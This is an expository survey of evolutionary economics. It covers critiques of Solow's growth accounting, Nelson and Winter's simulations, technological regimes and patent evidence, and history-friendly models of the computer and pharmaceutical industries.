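where $B$ is a constant that depends only on $a$. This is a Cobb–Douglas function in output per hour, with $B\,w^{1-a}r^{a}$ in the place of the productivity term $A$.

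In a hypothetical economy, output per hour is 10 dollars, the wage is 7, and 30 dollars of capital per hour earn 10 per cent. Some decades later, output per hour is 20 dollars, the wage is 14, and 48 dollars of capital per hour earn 12.5 per cent. Capital's share is 30 per cent in both years. Output per hour has doubled, and Solow's method attributes a factor of $1.6^{0.3}$, or 1.15, to capital and the remaining factor of 1.74 to technical change. The wage and the profit rate alone give the same 1.74, as $2^{0.7} \times 1.25^{0.3}$. The calculation works equally well whether the firms maximise profit, follow routines or take orders from a ministry.

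Anwar Shaikh illustrated the point in 1974 with an invented economy whose output and capital per worker spelled the word HUMBUG when plotted on a graph. He gave it a stable profit share, applied Solow's method, and got a nearly perfect Cobb–Douglas fit.

Solow replied that this was not a fair test of a production function. His 1957 method had calculated productivity afresh each year. When he instead assumed that productivity rose at a steady rate, the production function no longer fit Shaikh's invented data, so the identity doesn't guarantee a good fit by every statistical method. Shaikh answered that a more flexible path for productivity would restore the fit. That is true, but it concedes part of Solow's point, because a production function can fail if productivity has to follow a smooth trend, whereas it is very unlikely to if productivity is recalculated every year.

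Franklin Fisher reached a similar conclusion in 1971. He simulated economies of several firms, each with a Cobb–Douglas function with a different exponent, so that no production function existed for the economy as a whole. An aggregate Cobb–Douglas function still predicted wages well as long as labour's share happened to be roughly constant. Fisher concluded that the function seemed to work because the share was steady, reversing the common view that the function explained the steady share.

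This critique supports Nelson and Winter's claim that Solow's good fit is no evidence that firms choose the best point on a known production function, since that follows from the identity in two lines of algebra. But it also means that the good fit in their own simulation is no evidence for search and selection. Their simulated economy pays out all its revenue as wages and profits, so with a fairly steady labour share it would have produced a good Cobb–Douglas fit even if its firms had found their techniques in some other way.

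The identity doesn't explain why the shares are steady, but the model offers a possible explanation. If wages rise faster than productivity, returns fall. Firms then invest less and need fewer new workers, which slows the rise in wages. Returns also drop below 16 per cent at more firms, which then start to search, and this raises productivity. Both reactions help profits to recover. In Solow's framework, a Cobb–Douglas function and competitive pay keep the shares constant by assumption. The evolutionary account is more informative, though a rough match with forty years of national totals can't establish that it is correct.

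### What the firms' differences add

Nelson and Winter had a good reply to the complaint that they had only equalled Solow. Nelson accepts that standard growth theory explains the same national trends, but the evolutionary model also covers differences among firms, which Solow's model does not because it contains only one firm. In Windrum's account, Nelson and Winter first matched the totals and then asked whether the model could explain anything more, and it linked firms' success at innovation to the unequal sizes of firms and to changes in their market shares over time.

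The table of techniques above shows why the differences arise. At a wage of 60 cents, firms using A and firms using B are both satisfied, so they can coexist with quite different amounts of capital per worker. In the static theory, firms that know the same techniques and face the same prices would all choose A.

The model deserves more credit for reproducing some of these facts than others. Unequal firm size is easy to reproduce. Suppose that sixteen equal firms each double or halve in size every year on a coin toss. After four years of average luck, one firm is sixteen times its original size, four are four times theirs, six are back where they began, four have shrunk to a quarter and one to a sixteenth. The largest firm has 41 per cent of the industry and the five largest have 82 per cent, though no firm has innovated. Lasting gaps in productivity between firms are harder to produce by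 luck alone. A later section covers how large and lasting the real gaps are.

The simulation's advantage is also mainly over static theory. Firms differ in dynamic equilibrium theory too, so to improve on that theory, the simulation would have to reproduce a difference among firms that would not arise if they were all optimising.

### Different models, the same facts

Windrum thinks the early evolutionary models achieved their aim of showing that the approach was feasible. He criticizes their tests for being easy to pass. The models only had to match general facts, and conventional growth models could match Nelson and Winter's totals equally well.

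Later evolutionary models had the same difficulty with each other. Gerald Silverberg, Bart Verspagen and their co-authors built a group of growth models in which technical progress comes with new machines. A machine's profit rate is $(1 - w/a)/c$, where $w$ is the hourly wage, $c$ is the capital needed per unit of output and $a$ here means output per hour of labour. If an hour's work on a machine produces 10 dollars of output and $c$ is 2, the machine earns 20 per cent at a wage of 6 dollars, 10 per cent at 8 dollars and nothing at 10. If wages rise by 2 per cent a year from 6 dollars, firms can use it profitably for about 26 years. Firms in these models learn, and a firm's chance of innovating depends on its own research spending, the industry's average spending and how far the firm is behind best practice.

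In the 1990s, Giovanni Dosi and his co-authors built models in which the computer randomly assigns each firm rules for research and pricing, which the firm keeps for life. These models produce output similar to that of models in which firms revise their behaviour. In both, countries grow at different rates, and some take the lead while others catch up. Economists therefore cannot use those results to determine whether real firms learn. Windrum draws on the economist William Brock's warning that such regularities describe a long-run pattern and give little information about the process that generated it.

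Windrum also complains that modellers rarely checked how much their results depended on chance or on the settings they had picked. These models use random numbers, and a different sequence can produce a different history, so one attractive run does not show how a model usually behaves. Francesca Chiaromonte and Dosi reported a single run of a 1993 model. Silverberg and Verspagen were among the few who checked this systematically, and even in 2004 modellers had no agreed standard for doing so.

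Nelson and Winter deliberately varied four settings, which is better evidence than one attractive run. But a critic would also want to know what happens at a threshold of 10 or 25 per cent, because the threshold makes the firms satisficers. If simulated growth looked much the same with firms that search all the time, the match with American data would support search and imitation in general but would not be evidence for or against satisficing.

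### Rebuilding the model

Other economists have rebuilt and altered Nelson and Winter's models many times, but mostly for purposes other than explaining national growth. *The Nelson and Winter Models Revisited*, a 1996 paper by Esben Sloth Andersen and co-authors, offers prototypes for reconstructing the models of Schumpeterian competition, which are separate from the growth model and show firms competing by innovating within one industry. Windrum observes that the economists who extended Nelson and Winter's work wanted to explain industry dynamics, while those who wanted to explain national growth tended to build different kinds of models, such as Silverberg and Verspagen's. This work therefore adds little to the case that the original simulation explains the American figures.

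Some of the altered models show which assumptions matter. Witold Kwasnicki and Halina Kwasnicka let firms open a new plant to make a new version of the product, however far it was from what the firm already knew. Their firms quickly crowded into whatever activity had just proved profitable, and average performance rose in jumps. Nelson and Winter's firms, by contrast, mostly find techniques close to their own. The two models differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that productivity grows gradually in Nelson and Winter's model partly because firms' existing know-how limits which techniques they find.

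Murat Yildizoglu started from a version of the simulation in which firms always spend the same fraction of their profit on research, and added firms that adjust their spending in response to their own results and their rivals'. These firms learn by a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the rules that have worked best. They came to dominate the industry, and consumers and producers together were better off. A fixed research routine therefore survives in the simulation only while no firm has a better way to set its research budget. Defending fixed routines as a description of real firms requires evidence from the firms themselves.

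In 2000, Sidney Winter, Yuri Kaniovski and Dosi instead simplified the model until they could prove theorems about it. In their version, only new firms introduce new techniques. They proved results for cases where firms differ only in their use of capital or only in their use of labour, but needed simulation again when firms differed in both. A proof covers every run that satisfies its assumptions, so its result can't depend on a lucky run. But these proofs assume that established firms never innovate, which is plainly false of many industries.

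### Later models of whole economies

Economists now call simulations like this agent-based models, because they track many agents, such as firms and households, and add up what they do. The models have since become much larger, and economists have put some of them through harder tests than the one Nelson and Winter used.

Dosi, Giorgio Fagiolo and Andrea Roventini published a well-known model in 2010. Some of its firms make machines and look for better designs through research and imitation, and others buy the machines to make consumer goods. Households spend their wages, and firms cut investment when they expect poor sales, so this economy can have the slumps that were impossible in Nelson and Winter's. It grows without any outside source of technical change, and its investment swings more than its output, as in actual economies. The model also reproduces lasting productivity gaps between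 firms and their tendency to invest in bursts. When the three economists removed taxes and unemployment benefits, the simulated economy became less stable and unemployment rose.

Matching facts about both the whole economy and single firms in one simulation is much harder than matching a few national trends. Changing a setting to fit the business cycle better may worsen the fit to the distribution of firm sizes. But economists knew all these facts before anyone built the model, so it is reproducing them rather than predicting them. The same is true of models built around the history of one industry, which a later section covers.

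In a 2023 paper, Sebastian Poledna and co-authors built a detailed agent-based model of the Austrian economy from national accounts, business records and tables of what each industry buys from the others. They compared its forecasts for periods outside the data used to set it up with those of two standard rivals, a statistical model that extrapolates from past values and an equilibrium model in which households and firms optimise. Its forecasts were competitive with both. The Bank of Canada published a Canadian model of the same kind in 2022.

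These forecasts are the best evidence so far that simulated economies can be useful without optimising agents, and they meet the standard of predicting something beforehand. But they don't test Nelson and Winter's explanation of growth. The firms in Poledna's model form expectations by simple rules estimated from past data, which is in the spirit of the evolutionary theory, but each firm needs fixed amounts of labour, materials and capital per unit of output and doesn't search for a better technique. A good forecast of Austrian output over the next few quarters is therefore some evidence about how firms form expectations, but it doesn't show how much of the doubling of American productivity came from search, imitation and the growth of better firms.

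## When do new firms innovate, and when do established ones?

In some industries most innovations come from newcomers, and in others from firms that have innovated before. Evolutionary economists attribute the difference to the technology each industry uses. They have good evidence that the same technology is associated with a similar pattern of innovation in different countries, but weaker evidence about which features of a technology produce that pattern.

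### Schumpeter's two accounts

Joseph Schumpeter described both patterns. In *The Theory of Economic Development* (1911), the innovator is usually an outsider who starts a firm beside the old ones and drives some of them out of business. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), large companies do most of the innovating in their own research laboratories. He expected these companies to make the entrepreneur unnecessary and so undermine capitalism. Economists often call the patterns Schumpeter Mark I and Mark II, but "entrant-driven" and "incumbent-driven" are easier to remember.

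*Schumpeterian Competition in Alternative Technological Regimes* (1983) points out that Schumpeter treated innovation by new firms and innovation by large established ones as stages of history. Winter, who wrote the paper, agreed that company laboratories had become much more important since the nineteenth century. But entrepreneurs still led innovation in some industries while large firms led it in others, and he wanted to know why. He looked for the answer in each industry's technological regime, meaning its conditions for innovation, such as where new knowledge comes from and how easily rivals can copy it.

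Winter's explanation begins with how people come to found innovative firms. A founder typically already has a good idea, such as a fried chicken recipe, and wonders whether to sell it. Hardly anyone sets out to invent a recipe in order to get rich. Such ideas are more common when many people outside the industry know its technology, perhaps because they work for its suppliers or in a university. But a newcomer with a better recipe may still run a worse restaurant than established firms do if the business also depends on many skills that outsiders lack.

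### One model with two outcomes

In 1984, Winter published a simulation of a single industry based on these ideas. As in the growth model, firms find better techniques by research or imitation and use their profits to expand. A technique's productivity is its output per unit of capital, and the industry's total output determines the price. The more a firm spends on research and imitation, the more likely it is to find a technique. New techniques stay secret for two years on average. A firm can also borrow to expand, and it closes if it gets too small or loses money for too long. If its returns are below average, it may move its research budget towards the industry average, with some random error. Outsiders occasionally find a technique and start a firm if they expect to earn enough.

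Winter ran the model twice, for forty simulated years each time, changing two settings between the runs. Both runs began with the same founding firm, and in both an outsider could be expected to come up with a new technique about once every five years.

One difference between the runs was the source of knowledge. In the entrant-driven run, outsiders did a great deal of research, but a dollar of research seldom produced anything, whoever spent it. Outsiders did a tenth as much research in the incumbent-driven run, but every dollar spent on research, by outsiders or established firms, was ten times as likely to succeed. Outsiders were therefore as inventive as before, while established firms' research was ten times as productive.

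The other setting was how much of a firm's old technique an innovation replaces. It replaces all of it in the entrant-driven run, while in the incumbent-driven run the firm's new technique is the geometric mean of the new idea and the old technique. A newcomer in that run has no old technique, so it combines its idea with public knowledge, which never improves.

Suppose a new idea would by itself give a productivity of 0.30, an established firm is at 0.25, and a newcomer could reach 0.13 with public knowledge. If the idea replaces the whole technique, either firm can reach 0.30. Under the halfway rule, the established firm reaches $\sqrt{0.30 \times 0.25}$, or 0.27, and the newcomer reaches only $\sqrt{0.30 \times 0.13}$, or 0.20, which is below the established firm's original 0.25.

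| After forty years | Entrant-driven run | Incumbent-driven run |
|---|---|---|
| Innovations by new firms | 8 | 3 |
| Innovations by established firms | 4 | 68 |
| Number of firms | 14 | 8 |
| Largest firm's market share | 16% | 39% |
| Average age of the three largest firms | 15 years | 32 years |
| Output per unit of capital | 0.45 | 0.61 |

New firms out-innovated established ones by two to one in the entrant-driven run, while established firms led by about 23 to one in the incumbent-driven run. The ratio therefore shifted by a factor of about 45, but the change in research yields directly accounts for a factor of only ten. Winter attributes the rest to what happened during the runs. In the incumbent-driven run, the last innovative newcomer arrived in year nine, because later ones were too far behind. Established firms there raised their spending on innovative research from 2.8 to 4.4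 per cent of sales, while in the entrant-driven run it fell to 1.5 per cent. Selection contributed to both changes in spending, because firms that spent more on this research tended to gain capital share in the incumbent-driven run and lose it in the entrant-driven run.

Large firms also arose in the entrant-driven run, but they did not last. The leader at the end of the run had held more than half the market ten years earlier. A firm that had entered less than two years before the end had a technique about 28 per cent more productive than the leader's.

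Winter presented the two runs as extended numerical examples. With only one run of each kind, we can't tell how much of the difference came from luck, and because he changed both settings together, we can't tell which setting mattered more. The runs do show that one set of rules for firms can produce either of Schumpeter's patterns. This was useful because other economists could learn from it what to measure in real industries.

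### Four conditions of innovation

*Technological Regimes and Schumpeterian Patterns of Innovation* (Breschi, Malerba and Orsenigo, 2000) defines a technological regime by four conditions. Opportunity is the chance of innovating for a given amount of research spending. Appropriability is how well an innovator can prevent copying and keep the profit. Cumulativeness is how much new innovations build on earlier ones. When it is high, a firm that has innovated is more likely to do so again. The knowledge base is the kind of knowledge innovators need, which may be broad science or know-how specific to one use.

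The following table gives the effects they expected, with the other conditions held constant.

| Condition | New innovators | Concentration of innovation | Stability of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| More opportunity | more | either way | either way |
| Better protection from copying | fewer | higher | higher |
| More building on past work | fewer | higher | higher |
| Broad scientific knowledge | fewer | higher | no prediction |
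| Knowledge specific to one use | more | lower | no prediction |

Established innovators have an advantage when rivals can't copy their products, and also when new products build on their earlier work. Breschi and colleagues predict that they also have an advantage when innovation draws on broad science. Although anyone can read a physics journal, they argue that a firm needs trained staff and research experience to turn general science into a product, and established innovators are more likely to have both.

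Plentiful opportunities for innovation can either lower or raise market concentration. Outsiders can find things that the leaders have missed, but if the leaders can protect and build on what they find, an early success may put them too far ahead for others to catch up. This is plausible, but no observed link between opportunity and concentration can then contradict the theory unless the economist has also measured the other conditions.

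### Patents in several countries

Before testing these predictions, economists had to establish that industries follow distinct patterns. Malerba and Orsenigo, in *Schumpeterian Patterns of Innovation*, used patents from Germany, France, Britain and Italy up to 1986. In 1996 they repeated the study with European patents from 1978 to 1991, adding the United States and Japan. They measured how concentrated patenting was, how large the patenting firms were, how much the ranking of firms changed, and what share of patents went to firms new to the technology. Technologies with many newcomers also tended to have low concentration, smaller firms and unstable rankings. A technology that showed this pattern in one country usually showed it in the others.

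Malerba and Orsenigo attributed this to technological regimes, but they had measured only the patterns that regimes were supposed to explain. Breschi and colleagues needed separate evidence on the regimes, and took it from a survey that asked research managers at large European manufacturers how well patents and secrecy worked, where they got ideas and which sciences they used. The 437 business units they could match to patents worked in 26 technologies, which accounted for about two thirds of the 158,000 patent applications in their data from Italy, Germany and Britain. Some of their averages across countries show how far technologies differ:

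| Technology | Top four firms' share of patents | First-time applicants' share | Correlation between earlier and later rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil engineering | 10% | 64% | −0.45 |
| Industrial machinery | 13% | 47% | −0.35 |
| Vehicles | 34% | 31% | −0.26 |
| Electronic components | 44% | 27% | −0.10 |
| Organic chemicals | 49% | 11% | 0.17 |

Breschi and colleagues combined the three measures into one index for each country, which is high for technologies where established firms drive innovation. Of the 26 technologies, 18 fell on the same side of the index in every country with data. If the sides had been random, about eight would have. Computers and drugs were among the exceptions.

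The survey answers predicted the index in the expected directions. Incumbent-driven innovation was associated with better protection, more building on past work and more reliance on basic science. Entrant-driven innovation was associated with more reliance on applied science and on outside sources of ideas, the measure of opportunity.

The effects were modest. The measure of protection is the sum of four answers, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Raising all four from 2 to 4 lowers the predicted share of first-time applicants by about 9 percentage points and raises the top four firms' share by about 10. By comparison, the gap in the share of first-time applicants between civil engineering and organic chemicals is 53 points. The regime measures and country differences together account for about 12 per cent of the variation in the index.

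Countries also differ more than the index suggests. Given the same survey answers, first-time applicants' share was 27 points higher in Italy than in Germany, and 10 points higher in Britain than in Germany. The index doesn't show most of this difference because Breschi and colleagues calculated the index separately for each country. Technologies rank similarly by turbulence in each country, but the level of turbulence differs between countries.

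### Weak points in the evidence

Patents are a poor record of innovation in industries that protect their discoveries mainly by secrecy. They can also bias this test, because a firm that finds patents ineffective will rarely apply for them and may look like a newcomer when it does. Weak patent protection could therefore raise the measured share of newcomers without changing who innovates.

A first-time applicant is not necessarily a new firm either. A century-old steelmaker that applies for its first chemical patent counts as a new innovator in chemicals. Breschi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell which firms were actually new, although Schumpeter's early account is about new firms.

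Their measure of building on past work is also doubtful, and they call it very rough. The survey asked how far frequent technical improvements made a product hard or unprofitable to imitate, which is largely a question about protection from imitation. The 437 responses also contain less information than their number suggests, because every business unit in the same technology and country has the same index value. The index has at most 73 different values, and the reported significance tests do not account for this repetition.

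In a 1991 article, the American economist David Audretsch followed more than 11,000 American manufacturers founded in 1976 over ten years. They were more likely to survive in industries where small firms innovated a lot, and less likely to survive where production required large scale or a lot of capital. In 1995 he reported that new firms failed more often in industries that were highly innovative overall, but that the survivors grew faster. His work supports the idea that an industry's conditions affect newcomers' chances. But he identified entrant-driven industries by how much their small firms innovated, so his results cannot explain why small firms innovate more in some industries than in others.

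### A repeat of the test after twenty years

Fontana, Martinelli and Nuvolari (2021), in *Regimes reloaded! A reappraisal of Schumpeterian patterns of innovation, 1977–2011*, repeated the analysis with about 4.2 million inventions from eleven countries. In nine of the countries, industries with fewer new innovators again had more stable rankings and higher concentration. In Japan and South Korea, more concentrated industries had more new innovators and less stable rankings. For Japan, Fontana and colleagues point to its large conglomerates, which make many different products.

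The regime explanation held up less well. Fontana and colleagues could test it only for Italy, Germany and Britain, where better protection was again associated with incumbent-driven innovation. But building on past work had no clear effect, and the effect of opportunity was reversed, with industries that relied more on outside sources of ideas now more incumbent-driven. They suggest that firms with well-organised research may make better use of outside knowledge. That may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result. They also had to use cruder measures than the original study, for instance inferring protection from how many innovating firms had introduced something new to the market.

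They also found that nearly every country had moved towards the incumbent-driven pattern. One possible reason is that many industries have matured. Economists who study industry life cycles had already found that new firms often lead while a technology is young, and that a few large firms take over later. Another possible reason is that Schumpeter's 1942 forecast is coming true. The size of the shift is uncertain because the periods compared differ in length and overlap by different amounts, which affects how many firms count as new. If the shift is real, it is hard to explain with a theory that ties the pattern to the nature of the technology, unless the technologies' conditions changed in the same direction.

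Martin Srholec and Bart Verspagen raised a different objection in 2012, arguing that firms' innovation strategies differ much more within industries than between them. This limits how much an economist can infer about a firm from its industry. It is compatible with the patent evidence, since an industry can have a stable set of leading firms that each innovate in their own way.

Two other studies match the contrast between Winter's runs. Fulvio Castellacci found in 2007 that, across nine European countries, productivity grew faster in incumbent-driven industries. *Schumpeterian patterns of innovation and the sources of breakthrough inventions* (Fontana, Nuvolari and colleagues, 2012) used a magazine's annual awards for the 100 most significant new products and found that breakthroughs were more likely in entrant-driven settings. In Winter's simulation, too, established firms made faster progress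 overall through many small steps, while newcomers made rarer, larger advances. But Winter chose the research yields and the kind of innovation himself, so the match supports his choice of settings more than the theory behind them.

Technological regimes are arguably the evolutionary tradition's clearest testable result. Winter's model came before the patent studies, and economists stated in advance what effects they expected protection and cumulativeness to have. The similarity across countries could have disappeared in the larger data set, but it mostly held, as did the effect of protection. The full set of four conditions has not been confirmed.

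### Explanations with optimising firms

Economists who assume that firms optimise can explain both patterns too. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an invention than an outsider would, because the invention partly replaces profits the monopolist already earns. Suppose a monopolist earns 10 million dollars a year and a new product would earn 12 million. The monopolist would gain only 2 million by introducing it, while an outsider who took over the whole market would gain 12 million.

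Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that the threat of entry can reverse this. Suppose an outsider will develop the product if the monopolist doesn't, and competition will then leave each of them with 4 million. The monopolist would earn 12 million by developing it first, so it gains 8 million from doing so, while the outsider would gain only 4 million. Optimising firms can therefore produce either pattern, depending on whether the newcomer would replace the established firm or share the market with it.

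Wesley Cohen and Steven Klepper (1996) attributed large firms' advantage to their output. An improvement that saves a dollar per unit is worth a million dollars a year to a firm that makes a million units a year, but only ten thousand to a firm that makes ten thousand. Large firms therefore have reason to pursue improvements that would not pay for small ones. This also explains why large firms tend to get fewer patents per research dollar, since they also take on less promising projects. In a related model, Klepper showed that early entrants can grow, spend more on research and eventually shut out newcomers. Established firms can thus become an industry's main innovators without any change in its technological regime.

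John Sutton's 1998 theory explains only concentration. If customers readily switch to the best product, an industry of many small firms that compete through research cannot last, because one firm could spend far more than the rest and take much of the market. Concentration therefore cannot fall below a certain level, however large the market becomes. Small firms can survive in an industry that spends heavily on research if that research is divided among many separate kinds of product, as with liquid flow meters. Sutton's theory is in one respect easier to refute than the regime account, because an industry with heavy research spending, closely competing products and low concentration would count against it.

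The patent studies can't show whether firms follow routines or optimise. Breschi and colleagues took some of their predictions from models by Boyan Jovanovic and Saul Lach in which firms optimise, so finding the predicted effects supports those models as well.

Data from inside firms can separate the explanations better. In a 1993 study of firms that make the machines for printing circuits onto silicon chips, Rebecca Henderson found that established firms invested more than newcomers in small improvements, as one would expect from their incentives. But when they attempted radical redesigns, their research was significantly less productive than the newcomers'. Arrow's argument could explain why a monopolist spends little on a radical invention, but not why it gets poor results from what it does spend. Routines developed for the previous generation of machines could explain the poor results.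 A theorist who assumes optimisation can add that old know-how makes radical research less productive, but would then be accepting Winter's point that what a firm can do depends on what it has done before.

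## Can models built on industry histories explain computers and pharmaceuticals?

Simulations built on industry histories have shown that historians' explanations of the computer and pharmaceutical industries could be right, but have not confirmed them. The first evolutionary models had matched general facts. In *History-Friendly models*, Malerba, Nelson and colleagues (2001) wanted a harder test, so they tried to reproduce the order of events in a single industry. They call simulations that attempt this "history-friendly models".

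### Turning a history into a simulation

Historians usually explain an industry's development in words, for example by saying that IBM dominated large computers because its customers were reluctant to change supplier. Such an explanation can sound convincing even though it is hard to work out in one's head what happens when customer loyalty, research spending and luck all affect one another.

A history-friendly model turns a historian's explanation of an industry into rules for simulated firms and customers. The modellers choose settings that reflect what historians believe about the industry and check whether the simulation reproduces the main events. Then they change one cause at a time. For example, they might make customers less loyal to see whether the leading firm loses its dominance. If it does, loyalty matters in the model, and if it doesn't, the historian's explanation is incomplete.

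Capone, Malerba and colleagues (2019) point out in *History friendly models* that history also helps modellers make choices that would otherwise be arbitrary. For example, the computer model begins with only six firms because few firms tried to build computers at the start.

### IBM in mainframes and personal computers

Malerba and colleagues wanted their model to reproduce three facts. IBM became the leader in mainframes, the large computers used by corporations and laboratories, and kept its lead when microprocessors arrived. New firms opened the market for personal computers. IBM then entered that market and won a significant share, but did not dominate it.

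Computers in the model differ in performance and cheapness. Large firms care mostly about performance and individuals mostly about cheapness, and neither group buys anything until computers reach a minimum standard on both. At first, manufacturers can build only with transistors, which never become cheap enough for individuals. Microprocessors arrive at a date the modellers set, and they allow better computers for both groups and much cheaper ones.

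The six firms start with the same knowledge, but each has a random budget and a random direction of research that it can't change later. One may assign most of its engineers to improving performance and another to lowering the computer's price. A firm closes if it runs out of money before it has a computer to sell. The others repay their investors and spend fixed shares of their remaining profits on research and advertising. Firms progress faster when they spend more on research and have more experience with the technology, but progress slows as they approach the technology's limit.

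Brand loyalty enters through the customers' choice. The probability that a group of customers buys computer $i$ is proportional to

$$M_i^{c_1}\,(m_i+d_1)^{c_2}\,(A_i+d_2)^{c_3}.$$

Here $M_i$ is the computer's value to customers, $m_i$ is its maker's market share, and $A_i$ reflects the maker's advertising. The exponents determine how much each matters, and the constants $d_1$ and $d_2$ give newcomers a chance of making sales.

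Suppose an established firm has the whole market and offers a computer worth 10, while a newcomer offers one worth 12. The two firms advertise equally, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are both 1, and $d_1$ is 0.1. The newcomer has about a 10 per cent chance of making each sale, despite having the better machine. If $c_2$ were zero, so that market share did not matter, its chance would be about 55 per cent.

Established firms take time to switch to microprocessors. They are more likely to notice the new technology when transistors are near their limit and the newcomers' machines are improving. Switching costs money and makes much of their experience useless. Once the market for personal computers is large enough, a firm that has switched can set up a division to enter it. The division gets part of the parent's money and know-how, and starts with a design of average quality and a new, randomly chosen direction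 of research.

In the standard run, customer loyalty is strong for mainframes and weak for personal computers, where rival machines could run the same software as IBM's. One firm captures 80 to 90 per cent of the mainframe market within a few years and holds that share. It adopts microprocessors fairly quickly and later wins a substantial share of the personal computer market, but doesn't dominate it. The original paper, *'History-Friendly' Models of Industry Evolution* (1999), concludes that the historians' explanation is consistent and can generate the facts it is meant to explain.

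| Change to the standard settings | Result |
|---|---|
| Mainframe customers are less loyal | The mainframe market is much less concentrated |
| Microprocessors arrive earlier | Newcomers enter before any firm dominates mainframes, and the old firms win little of the market for personal computers |
| Research budgets and advertising matter more, and experience less | The mainframe leader's share of personal computers hardly changes |
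| The same, and the leader can start a personal computer division more cheaply and fund it better | The mainframe leader dominates personal computers too |

The leader also dominates because a firm with better computers earns more, spends more on research and improves faster. One firm still tends to take over if the modellers make quality more important to customers. Weaker loyalty can even make the market more concentrated, because customers move to the best machine and their money helps its maker stay ahead.

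Malerba and colleagues also tested IBM's choice to enter the new market through a separate division. If the leader instead designs its personal computer with its mainframe know-how, it gains market share more slowly but ends up slightly ahead. The separate division does much better if the new market needs a very different kind of computer. Henderson's evidence on chip-making equipment, in the previous section, suggests that real firms have trouble when old know-how no longer fits.

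### Breaking up the leader

The modellers next asked what would have happened if a government had split the mainframe leader into two firms, each with half of its money, engineers and customer loyalty. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares, which is 1 for a monopoly and 0.5 for two equal firms.

| Time between reaching a 75% share and the break-up | Mainframe market afterwards |
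|---|---|
| 1 year | Soon concentrates again, but less than without a break-up |
| 5 years | Takes longer to concentrate again and ends less concentrated than without a break-up |
| 10 years | One half becomes the new leader, and concentration ends near its level without a break-up |
| 20 years | Two large firms share the market |

If the leader is split in two after one year, it usually has no rivals yet. After five years it has several, and the two halves are close enough in size to these rivals to face real competition. After ten years, both halves are much bigger than their rivals, and one of them pulls ahead. After twenty years, so little technical progress remains that neither half can gain a decisive lead.

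The market for personal computers becomes less concentrated in every case, even when the break-up does little to reduce concentration in mainframes. Both halves can enter the new market after an early break-up, while a late one leads to only one entrant, with a smaller parent company. But if one half keeps all of the old firm's customer loyalty, it quickly dominates mainframes again.

Support for new firms works no better in the model. Malerba and colleagues tried helping firms before they had a product, helping small firms that had begun to sell, and paying for more firms to start. Only extremely large amounts of support lowered concentration. In preliminary runs, support worked better around the time microprocessors arrived.

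The American government sued IBM in 1969 but dropped the case in 1982 without breaking up the company, so economists can't compare these runs with a real outcome. The outcome after twenty years also depends on how long technical progress lasts, so changing that duration should easily overturn the results.

### When IBM made its own components

Another model by the same four economists, published in 2008, deals with vertical integration, which here means a computer firm making its own components. According to Usselman's *IBM and its Imitators* (1993), IBM bought components at first, then used transistors under licence from Texas Instruments, and finally built its own component factory for the System/360 computers it announced in 1964. For its 1981 personal computer, IBM went back to buying the main chip from a specialist, Intel.

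In the model, computer firms and component firms both build up know-how, and integration depends on how that know-how is spread between them. Three conditions have a large effect on integration. Large component sales outside the computer industry give chip specialists more money for research than a computer firm would spend on chips for its own use. A new technology that differs greatly from the last makes in-house know-how less valuable. Loyal customers help a computer firm become large enough to run its own factory.

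This addition is useful because it explains both of IBM's moves by the same causes. But a profit-maximising firm would also stop making chips when it could buy better ones, so we cannot tell from the pattern whether IBM was following a routine.

### Why no company dominated drugs

Pharmaceutical companies also spend heavily on research, but *Innovation and the Evolution of Industries* (2016), by Malerba, Nelson and colleagues, notes that none became an undisputed leader as IBM did. For much of the twentieth century, the companies found drugs by random screening, which is testing large numbers of compounds for useful effects. Malerba and Orsenigo published a model of the industry in 2002 and revised it with two co-authors in 2013.

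Firms in the model search at random among possible products, most of which are worthless. A firm that finds a promising one patents it, which temporarily stops rivals from copying it or making close variants. The firm then pays for development, which can fail. Each successful drug serves one of many separate markets, such as treatments for one disease. When the patent expires, other firms can imitate the drug.

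In the pharmaceutical model, discovering a drug doesn't make a firm more likely to find another with the same research effort, whether in the same market or a different one. This is the main difference from the computer model, where experience with a technology speeds up progress. A successful drug still brings in money for further research, but imitation eventually reduces that income.

Separate markets also limit concentration. Suppose there are 20 companies and each disease market ends up with a monopolist picked at random. With $n$ markets of equal size, the average Herfindahl index for the whole industry is

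$$\frac{1}{20} + \frac{19}{20\,n}.$$

The expected Herfindahl index is 1 with a single market, 0.24 with five and about 0.055 with 200. The last figure is close to the 0.05 of an industry with 20 equal firms, even though every patient in this example faces a monopoly.

Separate markets are not enough on their own to keep concentration low. Capone and colleagues ran the pharmaceutical model with 200 markets but made innovation unusually costly and uncertain, and concentration rose steadily to a fairly high level. When the government subsidised every firm's research, concentration stayed much lower and firms opened up 60 per cent more markets. Nearly all of the benefit came from subsidies early in the industry's life. Compared with no policy, firms opened up only about 10 per cent more markets under a policy that favoured those with the most past discoveries, and 15 per cent fewer under one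 that directed research to the largest markets.

These runs were meant to study policy, so they don't test the model against the industry's history. But they suggest that concentration stays low only if many firms can afford to keep searching.

From the 1970s, molecular biology let firms search for compounds that act on a known cause of disease. By the model's logic, this should help experienced firms if what they learn about one drug helps them find the next, though separate markets would still stop any one firm from taking over the industry. In practice, many new biotechnology firms licensed their discoveries to established companies or worked with them, and no firm came to dominate pharmaceuticals as IBM had dominated computers.

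### Testing the theory without a simulation

Steven Usselman, a historian of technology, tested Nelson and Winter's theory on the computer industry by comparing firms and countries. By the mid-1950s, IBM had about 85 per cent of the American market. Usselman attributes this mainly to its older business of leasing punched-card accounting machines. IBM's salesmen worked closely with customers to find new uses for the machines, and workers at its factory in Endicott, New York, were used to adapting them. This experience helped IBM because early computers needed the same kind of work.

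The American military was the main early customer for computers. The Air Force chose IBM for a huge air defence project because of its experience in assembly and service, although the system's academic designer preferred several other firms. Usselman thinks IBM also benefited from its willingness to buy components from others and let customers influence its designs.

The large electrical companies General Electric and RCA tried to compete with IBM and failed. They knew more about components than IBM did, but Usselman suggests they failed because they had little experience selling complex machines to ordinary businesses. He calls this explanation speculative because he knew of no detailed studies of the two companies' computer production.

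The British Tabulating Machine Company made IBM's machines under licence until 1949 but never developed IBM's skill in production engineering. In 1968 the British government encouraged a merger to create a rival to IBM, but the merged company did poorly. Japan's government instead helped create demand for computers, protected the market from imports and let several domestic firms compete. Their share of the Japanese market rose from 18 per cent in 1961 to 54 per cent in 1966.

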